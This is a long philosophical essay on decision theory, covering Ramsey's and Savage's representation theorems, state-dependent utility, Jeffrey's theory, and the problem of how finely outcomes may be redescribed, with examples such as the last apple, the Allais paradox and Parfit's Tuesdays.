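Frank Ramsey solved this problem in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He imagined an experimenter who could convince people that he had the power of the Almighty, and could therefore offer them any course of events on any condition. The method starts from an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how good things are for the person. For Carla, this might be the proposition that France's post office handled an even number of letters last year.

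1. Find a belief of one half. Carla prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. Offer her a choice between "Cardiff if the number is even, Amsterdam if it is odd" and the same gamble with the cities swapped. Suppose she is indifferent. If P is her degree of belief in "even", then P × u(Cardiff) + (1 − P) × u(Amsterdam) equals P × u(Amsterdam) + (1 − P) × u(Cardiff). Since the two cities differ in utility, P must be 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* also derives.
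2. Use it to measure utilities. Give Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. If Carla finds Dublin exactly as good as "Cardiff if even, Amsterdam if odd", its utility is 0.5. If she finds Bangkok as good as "Cardiff if even, Dublin if odd", its utility is 0.75. We can go on halving the gaps for as long as we like.
3. Use the utilities to measure other beliefs. Suppose Carla is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and "Cardiff if the Danube is longer than the Dnieper, Amsterdam otherwise". Her degree of belief that the Danube is longer must then be 0.75.

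In general, if a sure outcome is as good as a gamble on some proposition, the degree of belief in that proposition is

P = [u(sure outcome) − u(worse prize)] / [u(better prize) − u(worse prize)].

This is a ratio of utility gaps, so the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale cancel out.

Step 1 relies on one law of probability, that Carla's degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The swap shows only that she gives "even" and "odd" the same weight, so we need this law to conclude that the weight is 0.5. The *Notes* point out that Ramsey's definition of probability relies on the same assumption.

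Ethically neutral propositions are harder to find than the example suggests. If the proposition were that Carla's brother passed his exam, "Cardiff if he passed" would pair the holiday with good news, and her choices would reflect both. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a representation theorem that doesn't need ethical neutrality. Elliott describes Ramsey's own theorem as somewhat incomplete, and Ramsey never published a full proof. Ramsey's work had little influence on decision theory until after the American statistician Leonard Savage had published a different system.

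### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage separated an agent's desires about outcomes from her beliefs about *states*, which are ways the world might be that she cannot affect. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, retell Savage's example of a man, here John, who is finishing an omelet. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he doesn't know whether the sixth is good.

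| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |

John has three acts to choose from, but Savage's theorem requires him to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. With the six outcomes and two states in this table, that makes 36 acts, including impossible ones such as an act that produces a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten.

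Savage inferred the agent's beliefs from these preferences by looking at which event the agent would rather stake a prize on. If John prefers winning €10 if the egg is good to winning €10 if it is rotten, he considers "good" more likely. To put a number on his belief, we can compare the egg with coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose John doesn't mind which of these sequences a prize is staked on. If he would rather stake it on "rotten" than on a set of 102 sequences, but prefers a set of 103 to "rotten", his probability for a rotten egg lies between 102/1,024 and 103/1,024, or about 10%. More tosses would narrow the range. Once all the states have probabilities, acts resemble lotteries, so Savage could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive utilities.

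His first six axioms are enough for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. (A seventh extends the result to the others.)

| Axiom | What it requires of John | Role |
|---|---|---|
| P1, ordering | He can rank any two acts, and his rankings are transitive | Demand of reason |
| P2, sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcome in some states, that outcome doesn't affect how he ranks them | Demand of reason |
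| P3, state neutrality | If he prefers one outcome to another, he prefers it in every state he considers possible | Demand of reason, also needed to infer beliefs |
| P4 | Which of two events he would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize | Demand of reason, also needed to infer beliefs |
| P5 | He is not indifferent between all acts | Needed for the mathematics |
| P6, non-atomicity | If he prefers one act to another, he can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one piece leaves his preference intact | Needed for the mathematics |

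By the theorem, if John's preferences satisfy the axioms, he ranks acts by their expected utility under some probability function and some utility function. Only one probability function fits his preferences, and his utilities are as unique as they were for lotteries.

### Demands of reason and demands of the proof

Nobody thinks that rationality forbids complete indifference. Someone who didn't care about anything could still be sure that it will rain, but they would have no preferences from which we could infer that belief. P5 excludes such people. John couldn't reasonably blame himself for violating P6 either. It requires events of arbitrarily small probability, and the usual defence is that he can always imagine another coin toss.

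The theorem also relies on assumptions that Savage did not list as axioms. One is that for every outcome there is a *constant act*, which produces that outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller who chooses a plane over a train, then finds at the airport that her flight is cancelled. A constant act for "arrives by plane" would get her there by plane even if the flight were cancelled. They prove that, for acts with finitely many outcomes, the theorem needs only two constant acts that the agent doesn't find equally good, as long as each outcome is one that some act could actually produce. They also drop Savage's requirement that the agent's events include all countably infinite combinations of other events. So some of the implausible demands came from Savage's way of proving the theorem.

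The axioms in the middle of the table cause more trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, state neutrality (P3) fails for anyone who enjoys lemonade on hot days but not on cold ones, unless we describe the outcomes more finely. We can treat "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" as separate outcomes, each equally good in every state. But the agent must then rank an impossible act, one that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. The more detail we add to make P3 reasonable, the more of these impossible acts she has to rank.

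The sure-thing principle forbids the Allais choices for the same reason that independence does, but it is plausible only if the agent's acts don't affect how likely the states are. Consider a smoker who divides the future into "I live past 70" and "I don't". She would enjoy smoking in either state, so if she compares her options state by state, she should smoke. This ignores that smoking makes an early death more likely. Savage would have her use different states, such as the ways her body might react to smoking. But to know which states are suitable, we must already know which events she believes are independent of her acts, and Savage meant to infer her beliefs from her preferences.

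### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

From Ben's purchase of the policy alone, an observer couldn't tell whether he dreaded losing the bicycle or thought a theft likely. Savage's theorem lets us separate the two if we know enough of Ben's preferences, but only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which no preference can confirm.

Omar bets on an election between the Left and the Right. On the first description, he thinks each party has a 50% chance and cares about prizes equally whoever wins. On the second, he thinks the Left has an 80% chance, but everything matters four times as much to him if the Right wins. Multiplying his original utilities by 0.625 if the Left wins and by 2.5 if the Right wins gives the second description. Here is a bet whose prizes have utilities of 40 and 80 on the first description.

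| | Left wins | Right wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 60 |
| Second description | 0.8 × (0.625 × 40) = 20 | 0.2 × (2.5 × 80) = 40 | 60 |

Because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, the two descriptions also agree about every other act, so no choice between acts could show which is correct.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, proves the general result. If we multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide all utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, the ranking of acts stays the same. Because there are infinitely many ways to do this, Savage's probability is unique only given the convention that constant acts have constant utility. Karni objects that no choice could refute this convention. Savage's axioms don't imply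 it either. P3 and P4 hold for Omar on both descriptions, because multiplying all utilities in a state by the same positive number changes neither the order of the outcomes nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

The statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane had made the same point in 1990, using currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. Suppose a token will be worth €4 if the Left wins and €1 if the Right wins, and that Omar values each extra euro as much as the last. If he is indifferent between getting €1 if the Left wins and €1 if the Right wins, he will value a token paid if the Left wins four times as highly as one paid if the Right wins. Someone who assumes that a euro is worth the same to him whoever wins will conclude that he gives the Left a 50% chance, while someone who assumes this about tokens will conclude that he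 gives it 80%.

Some people's preferences cannot be described with constant utilities. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, imagine someone who buys life insurance and is more cautious about money paid if he dies than about money paid if he lives. His utility for an amount of money is the amount itself if he lives and its square root if he dies. Let F be an event with probability 1/20 in which he lives, and G an event with probability 1/3 in which he dies.

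| Prize | Expected utility if staked on F | Expected utility if staked on G | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1/20 × 100 = 5 | 1/3 × 10 = 3.33 | F |
| $25 | 1/20 × 25 = 1.25 | 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 | G |

Which event he would rather bet on depends on the size of the prize, so he violates P4, although he satisfies Savage's other axioms. Karni and Schmeidler replace P4 with a weaker axiom that applies only to comparisons within "lives" or within "dies". Expected utility still represents his preferences, but the utilities now depend on the event, and the probabilities are not unique.

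Both descriptions of Omar predict the same bets, even after he learns something, so it might seem that nobody needs to know which is true. Karni and Schmeidler point out that if we update two such descriptions by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, they give different probabilities but the same preferences.

The difference matters if Omar also follows a rule, such as Lewis's, that matches beliefs to known chances. Suppose he learns that the vote was tied and that a fair coin will decide the election. If the first description is correct, he already gave each party a 50% chance and will bet as before. If the second is correct, his confidence in the Left falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and a bet that pays a prize if the Right wins becomes worth four times as much to him as one that pays the same prize if the Left wins. His bets after the tie would show which description was right.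 The test depends on the rule, because coherence alone would let him stay at 0.8.

In a related method, agents rank lotteries over combinations of states and prizes, such as a 50% chance of "the Left wins and Omar gets €100" and a 50% chance of "the Right wins and he gets nothing". *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) shows how this second set of preferences can yield a unique probability even when utilities vary between states, provided it agrees with the first set within each state. But nobody can offer Omar an election result as a prize, so he has to say what he would prefer. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two theories of this kind and finds that only one guarantees unique probabilities. Those probabilities may differ from the ones the conventional method yields, even when an agent's preferences look the same in every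 state.

Karni's own solution uses states that people can influence. A patient sees the result of a cholesterol test and then chooses an exercise regimen and an insurance policy. In principle, some policy would compensate him for illness so exactly that he would be equally well off healthy or ill. Under that policy, the test result wouldn't change how he ranks the regimens, so we can identify the policy from his choices and use it to separate his beliefs from his utilities. Karni adds that an insurer who separates them incorrectly might, after new information arrives, offer a policy that the customer accepts but that gives him the wrong incentives. The solution doesn't help with Omar if he can't influence the election.

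Savage's theorem also assumes a list of states and outcomes, which the theorist usually writes. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start instead with preferences between instructions, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise do nothing". They prove that if these preferences satisfy suitable axioms, we can derive states and outcomes from them as well as probabilities and utilities. But many sets of states and outcomes fit the same preferences.

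### Jeffrey's theory and its looser fit

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by giving up the division between states, outcomes and acts. In his theory of 1965, an agent has both beliefs and desires about *propositions*, which are claims that can be true or false. "It rains" is a proposition, and so is "I quit smoking". How desirable a proposition is depends on the different ways in which it could be true:

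Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ given p) + … + Des(pₙ) × P(pₙ given p)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the ways p could be true, and P(p₁ given p) is the probability of p₁ if p is true. Suppose the smoker assigns these numbers.

| | Desirability if she lives past 70 | Desirability if she doesn't | Probability of living past 70 | Desirability overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Quit | 9 | 3 | 0.8 | 7.8 |

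Smoking is better by one unit whether or not she lives past 70, yet quitting is more desirable overall. She can describe her decision as she sees it, without first finding states that her acts don't affect.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, it uses two axioms about propositions that can't both be true. *Averaging* says that "p or q" is neither better than both p and q nor worse than both. *Impartiality* provides a test for equal probability. Suppose the agent considers p and q equally good and a third proposition, r, better than either. If she also considers "p or r" as good as "q or r", she must consider p and q equally likely, since otherwise she would prefer the combination in which r had the larger share of the probability. Impartiality requires the same result for every other choice of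 r. Averaging is easy to accept as a demand of reason, but Jeffrey himself wrote of impartiality, "The axiom is there because we need it." The theorem also requires, much as P6 does, that the agent can always divide a proposition into finer ones.

Bolker's axioms determine less than Savage's do. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences yet disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Here is an example, with desirabilities measured so that their average over all possibilities is 0.

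| | Probability, first description | Desirability, first description | Probability, second description | Desirability, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.40 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.875 |
| Rain | 0.60 | −2 | 0.36 | −3.33 |

To get the second description, we compute a factor for each proposition by multiplying its desirability by 0.2 and adding 1. We then multiply the proposition's probability by this factor and divide its desirability by it. The factor is 1.6 for sun and 0.6 for rain. If we do this for every finer proposition too, both descriptions give the same ranking of all the propositions. The first describes someone who expects rain and mildly dislikes it, and the second describes someone who expects sun and would hate rain.

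The conversion works only if the number is always positive, so it requires every proposition to have a desirability above −5. A positive multiplier smaller than 0.2 would allow worse propositions, and a negative one would instead limit how good they can be. The agent has a single probability function only if desirabilities have no limit in either direction, because every such conversion then fails.

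Many economists hold that we can learn about beliefs only through preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be why they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce sides with Jeffrey, arguing that we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences alone to determine a person's beliefs, and that Savage derived unique probabilities only by assuming conditions that are too strong. Anyone who wants a unique probability can add axioms about which propositions the agent considers more likely than others. Richard Bradley proved that the probability is unique if the agent also ranks conditional propositions ("if it rains, the match is off") and some further axioms hold.

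Joyce seems right about the first point, because even Savage's probabilities depend on a convention. But his remedy requires evidence about beliefs that doesn't come from preferences. For example, we might ask the person in the table whether she expects rain.

### Whether the functions describe a mind

Even if we adopt Savage's convention and settle on the first description of Omar, it remains open whether anything in his head corresponds to the number 0.5. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described an alternative kind of belief, measured from 1 to 10, whose degree is nine times the probability plus one. On this scale Omar believes in each party's victory to degree 5.5. The two degrees add up to 11, while a certainty has degree 10, so his beliefs break the laws of probability. If he follows a decision rule that corrects for the different scale, he still makes exactly the same choices as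 before.

Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give an example that is harder than Zynda's to dismiss as a mere change of scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They replace each probability p below 1 by 1/(1 − p) − 2, and a probability of 1 by infinity. Impossible events then have degree −1, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 become 0, 2 and 8. These numbers put events in the same order as the probabilities, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them are different. Representation theorems show that only one *probability* function fits an agent's preferences under a given convention, so any number of functions that are not probabilities could fit them too.

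This also weakens an argument by the philosopher David Christensen, who proposes a norm rather than assuming that preferences reveal beliefs. The norm is that someone more confident of B than of A should prefer to stake a good prize on B. He argues that this norm and the axioms together require degrees of belief to be probabilities. But Meacham and Weisberg point out that degrees of belief of −1, 0, 2 and 8 satisfy the norm just as well, because it concerns only their order.

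Zynda concluded that only what all these descriptions have in common is real. Omar may consider one event more likely than another, but it isn't a fact about him that he considers it *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this gives up too much. You could decide almost immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that your degrees of belief are much further apart in the first case. On Zynda's view, we also couldn't say that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

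The theorem could even get the order of a person's beliefs or desires by strength wrong. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, and these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

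One can reply that no mind could work like that, since beliefs and desires are by nature the states that produce preferences. Meacham and Weisberg accept that such a link would close the gap, but insist that it is an additional claim, which the theorem doesn't supply. If the claim is empirical, it needs evidence, and psychologists have found that people often violate the axioms and that other theories predict their choices better. I think the Holmes case shows only that the link needs an argument.

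Many economists would decline to answer the question about minds. Like constructivists about utility, they think both functions only summarise preferences, so it doesn't matter what Holmes is secretly thinking. Ramsey himself moved some way in this direction in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he gave up his earlier psychological reading of probability and instead treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

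Meacham and Weisberg think this defence saves the theorem but makes it uninteresting. Suppose we define a person's degrees of belief as whatever numbers the theorem assigns to her. Then most people have no degrees of belief, because their preferences violate the axioms. Those who do have them maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so is pointless. If the claim is only that people should act *as if* they maximised expected utility, it repeats the argument's starting assumption that their preferences should satisfy the axioms.

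A summary of preferences is more useful than the last objection suggests. The axioms alone imply which raffle ticket Carla should take, but her utilities let us calculate the answer, and would do the same for any other ticket. However, a summary of preferences can't support a criticism of someone's beliefs. Omar's bets fit a confidence of 0.5 in the Left as well as one of 0.8, so a friend who accuses him of overconfidence would need other evidence, such as what Omar says when asked, or how he bets once he hears that a coin will decide the election.

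## How the description of outcomes decides what the theory forbids

A dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, uses this example to argue that choices alone cannot show whether someone is consistent.

Suppose a person politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there are two. If her options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", she prefers nothing in the first case and an apple in the second, and no utility function can represent both preferences. She also violates what economists call *contraction consistency*, which says that whatever you pick from a longer menu, you should still pick after some of the other options are removed. If "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves one for somebody else" are treated as separate outcomes, her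 preferences are consistent. They can be represented by a utility of 2 for an apple that leaves one for somebody else, 1 for nothing and 0 for the last apple.

Sen concludes that we can't call a set of choices consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The earlier examples supplied Ana's three outcomes and Carla's three holidays. In real cases somebody has to list the outcomes, and what the axioms forbid depends on how finely that person distinguishes them.

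Sometimes a menu changes a person's choice because she learns something from it. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away when the invitation is to tea or cocaine. Suppose tea with a respectable host has utility 10 for her, staying away 5, and tea with a cocaine user 0. If she at first puts the chance of cocaine in the house at 10%, going has an expected utility of 9. Once the host offers cocaine, the expected utility of going for tea falls to 0. Her information has changed, but her preferences haven't. The second apple, by contrast, gives the diner no new information but changes what the diner would be doing by taking one.

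Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that such redescriptions save the axioms only trivially. Once "the last apple" is a separate outcome, the two menus have no apple in common, so leaving the last apple no longer violates contraction consistency. That is true of these two menus, but if the diner is polite, she should also leave the last pear and take an apple from a bowl of five. She might do neither, which would be evidence against the politeness explanation.

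### "$0 with regret"

The Allais choices can be redescribed too. Someone who turns down a sure $2,400 and then draws ticket 1, which pays nothing, will regret it. If she draws ticket 1 in the second choice, she can tell herself that she would probably have won nothing anyway. So we relabel the outcome of ticket 1 in the first choice as "nothing, with regret".

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
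|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $0 with regret | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

The two choices used to be identical once tickets 35–100 were set aside. Now ticket 1 gives "$0 with regret" in the first risky option and plain $0 in the second, so independence no longer requires the same answer to both choices. If $0, $2,400 and $2,500 keep their earlier utilities of 0, 10 and 11, and "$0 with regret" has utility r, then the first risky option is worth 10.23 + 0.01r and the safe one 10. She therefore chooses the safe option if r is below −23. She still chooses the risky option in the second choice, where the utilities are unchanged.

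Regret this strong puts "$0 with regret" more than twice as far below plain $0 as $2,400 is above it. (If $2,500 had utility 10.5, an r of −7 would be enough.) The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with this flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero".

Baccelli and Mongin also ask why only one prize gets a label. Someone who plays safe and draws ticket 7 has missed $2,500, and may regret that. Theories of regret usually compare, ticket by ticket, what you got with what the other option would have paid. On that measure, choosing the risky option leads to a regret of 10 on ticket 1, and choosing the safer option leads to a regret of 1 on tickets 2–34. These figures are the same in both choices, so someone who wants to keep her greatest possible regret small will play safe both times. A proper theory of regret therefore doesn't explain the Allais choices. (One by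 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden does, but only if each option has its own separate draw.)

Disappointment works better, because it depends on how a prize compares with the other prizes the same gamble could have paid. Suppose utility falls by one unit for every $100 by which a prize falls short of the gamble's average.

| | Average prize | Expected utility of the money | Expected disappointment | Total |
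|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $2,409 | 10.23 | 0.30 | 9.93 |
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Second choice, risky | $825 | 3.63 | 5.53 | −1.90 |
| Second choice, safer | $816 | 3.40 | 5.39 | −1.99 |

These are the Allais choices. But if we describe the prizes only as amounts of money, she violates independence, because changing the prize on tickets 35–100 changes the average, which changes how bad ticket 1 feels. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that theories of these feelings can preserve independence or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both.

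The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the expected-utility rule, let utility depend on more than money, and constrain the utility function. One unit per $100 is such a constraint. Any rate between about 0.77 and 1.62 units yields the Allais choices, but each rate also predicts choices among other gambles. Those predictions could be wrong, so a redescription of this sort is a testable claim about her.

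Baccelli and Mongin find that redescribing outcomes works best on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", and no probabilities for the three colours fit both preferences. Suppose we treat the unknown mix of balls as the state and the chance of winning as the outcome. A bet on red then yields a chance of 1/3 whatever the mix, while a bet on black yields 0, 1/3 or 2/3. If someone's utility for a chance is its square root, and she considers all three mixes equally likely, her expected utility is 0.58 for red and 0.46 for black, and 0.82 for "black or yellow" and 0.80 for "red or yellow". Under these assumptions, the theory implies her preferences rather than merely allowing them. But she can no longer treat a raffle for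 raffle tickets as equivalent to a single raffle with the same overall chance of winning.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The axioms let us divide outcomes until no two are alike. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function. He took an outcome to be a whole *history*, which is everything that happens from beginning to end, including what the agent does. If a robot only twitches, we can assign utility 1 to the history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximises utility. If chance plays a part, we can assign utility 1 to every history in which the robot acts as it actually would. The same method works for a chess player, a thermostat, or the choices of Nina, whose preferences between sums of money go round in a circle.

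This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Nina has no utility function for sums of money, but the theorem doesn't require outcomes to be sums of money. If outcomes are entire histories of the world, an agent never gets to choose an outcome on one occasion and reject it on another, because only one history ever happens. And most of the axioms concern lotteries, but nobody has ever watched an agent choose between lotteries over entire histories.

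Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, applies this to an agent that travels in a circle, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose it cares only about where it ends up and how much money it has. Let F, J and B be what it is worth to the agent, in dollars, to be in each of the three cities. If it prefers each trip to staying put, then

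J − 50 > F, B − 50 > J and F − 50 > B.

Adding these up gives F + J + B − 150 > F + J + B, which is impossible. But if the agent cares about whole histories, it only has to prefer a round trip costing $150 to staying at home for free, as many people do. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that otherwise everyone who flew to Paris and back would count as having been money-pumped by the airline. The academic who paid the dean $60 to get her own contract back could say that she enjoyed the swaps, since the argument against her assumed that she cared only about contracts and money.

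Ngo points out that requiring outcomes to be final states would exclude ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and we might not be able to tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether that has happened. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

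The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. If any such difference can matter, even an agent that cares only about states can never be caught in a cycle. We usually ignore these differences without noticing. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, you seem inconsistent, although the second time you would have both an ice cream and the memory of refusing one. Ngo argues that we are relying on our own sense of which differences matter, and that no theorem requires an agent to share it. He later doubted that his precise definitions of the two kinds of consistency were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

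### Limits on what counts as a different outcome

The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that if we can describe outcomes however we like, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Most of those who reply try to limit the descriptions, but they disagree about what should set the limit.

John Broome holds that reason determines how finely outcomes should be described. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice explains that staying home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. He therefore has four outcomes, which he ranks without a cycle, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

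Broome worries that anyone could escape transitivity this way, and he offers two remedies. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other allows any distinction but adds *rational requirements of indifference*, which require the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes when there is no good reason to prefer one. If fear of looking cowardly isn't a good reason, Maurice must be indifferent between his two ways of staying home, and his preferences form a cycle again.

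The second remedy works for the traveller but not for the twitching robot. If reason requires the traveller to be indifferent between having gone round the loop and having stayed put, she shouldn't pay $150 to go round it. If the robot has to be indifferent between all patterns of twitching, no pattern is a mistake. A requirement of indifference can only rule out behaviour in which the agent gives up something else it wants, as the traveller gives up money.

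Baccelli and Mongin find the phrase "makes it rational" ambiguous. It could mean that the preference fits the agent's other attitudes. The diner then counts as rational because she wants to be polite, but anyone with strange enough attitudes would count as rational too. Or it could mean that the attitudes themselves are justified, in which case we would have to decide whether the occasion calls for politeness before we could judge her choice of fruit. Broome needs the second meaning, since the first rules out almost no preferences.

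Philip Pettit instead counts two outcomes as different if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. The diner doesn't want to be greedy, so for her taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking an apple when others remain, and we needn't decide whether she is right to care. But this rule limits how we can describe outcomes only if we have evidence of the agent's desires beyond the choices we are trying to explain. Otherwise we could credit the robot with a desire to twitch in exactly the way it does. Pettit accepts that decision theory can't supply this evidence by itself and has to rely on everyday psychology.

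James Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying home *because* of what staying home would mean when he could have gone mountaineering. If so, his preferences are rational, but if he just hadn't noticed that they form a cycle, they aren't. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because "home instead of Rome" means staying home when mountaineering isn't an option, but he can still say which he would prefer.

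Mamou objects that the test gives wrong answers. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for her the special outcome is Rome. She loves the city but gets homesick there if she could have stayed at home. She doesn't prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, so she fails the test, although her choices make sense. Alanis differs from her only in having the preference the test requires. She passes, but that preference doesn't explain her choices.

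Dreier could reply by asking about every outcome in every context. Three menus of two options each give six outcomes and fifteen pairs to compare, only three of which anyone could offer. Mamou thinks this is too much to demand of an agent before we call her rational. It does seem excessive as a routine, but Mamou's cases count only against one particular question. We can still try to find out what the person cares about, and for Mauricette we only have to ask about Rome.

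Asking also helps with an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Suppose 600 people have a disease. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most choose the gamble. We could make these choices consistent by treating "saved" and "doesn't die" as different outcomes. But someone who sees both descriptions side by side and says the wording doesn't matter to her can't defend her choices that way.

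Asking is less useful when the distinctions are subtle. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that someone who makes the Allais choices could tell us whether she thinks of her prizes as "$0 with regret" and "$0 without regret". She may say that she feared regret, but the fear could affect her preferences in several ways.

If we can't ask, we may be able to limit descriptions by simplicity and fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea that an agent's preferences are whatever best balances the two across all of her attitudes. Suppose we watch the diner at 20 meals and record whether she takes an apple at each. There are 2²⁰ possible records, or about a million. "She takes one unless it's the last" fits only one of them. Shah's recipe fits them all, so we learn nothing when it fits hers, and we can't use it to predict what she'll do at meal 21.

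This seems the best way to decide between descriptions when choices are all we have. But what counts as simple depends on the concepts we start with. This method also gives us a reason to believe that someone has certain preferences, not a rule about which preferences she may have. A woman with a long, complicated list of wishes about fruit might be hard to understand without being irrational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a view, which it associates with the philosopher Francesco Guala, that accepts that the theory is empty. On this view, expected-utility theory is a way to organise what we say about people's beliefs and desires, so if someone seems to violate it, we have described them badly. That is quite a good account of how we understand the diner. But it means the theory is no longer normative, because someone who makes the Allais choices could not be making a mistake.

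Behaviourism, a related view, avoids referring to anything unobservable. Guala (2012) points out in *Are preferences for real?* that behaviourists have to deny that preferences cause actions, and that they cut the economic theory of choice off from psychology.

### Hume's finger and Parfit's Tuesdays

David Hume wrote in 1740 that it isn't irrational to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false judgement. Philosophers call a descendant of his view *moderate Humeanism*. It holds that rationality requires our preferences to be consistent but doesn't otherwise restrict what we want.

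Broome thinks moderate Humeans face a dilemma. If they accept requirements of indifference, they stop being Humeans, because they are saying that some preferences are irrational in themselves, whatever else the person prefers. If they don't, they must allow every pattern of preferences between options that someone could actually face, because consistency never rules any of them out.

Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays shows how much a requirement of indifference adds. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much. His preferences can be consistent. Now suppose that reason requires him to be indifferent between the same agony on Tuesday and on Wednesday. He prefers mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday, so by transitivity he should prefer mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Tuesday. He prefers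 the opposite, so he is now inconsistent. But he is inconsistent only because of the requirement, and accepting it means accepting that the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. That is a claim about what he should want, so Broome's remedy does give up the claim that only consistency is required.

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by separating decision theory from the choice of descriptions. Decision theory starts from a description that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, and we can use it to judge her preferences only under that description. Choosing the description requires another theory, which doesn't exist yet, and Mamou thinks that expecting decision theory to do this as well is like a category mistake. This protects the formal theory but makes every verdict conditional. For example, if home, Rome and mountaineering are all that matter to Maurice,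 he is inconsistent. Mamou admits that someone could still argue, when choosing descriptions, that certain desires are irrational.

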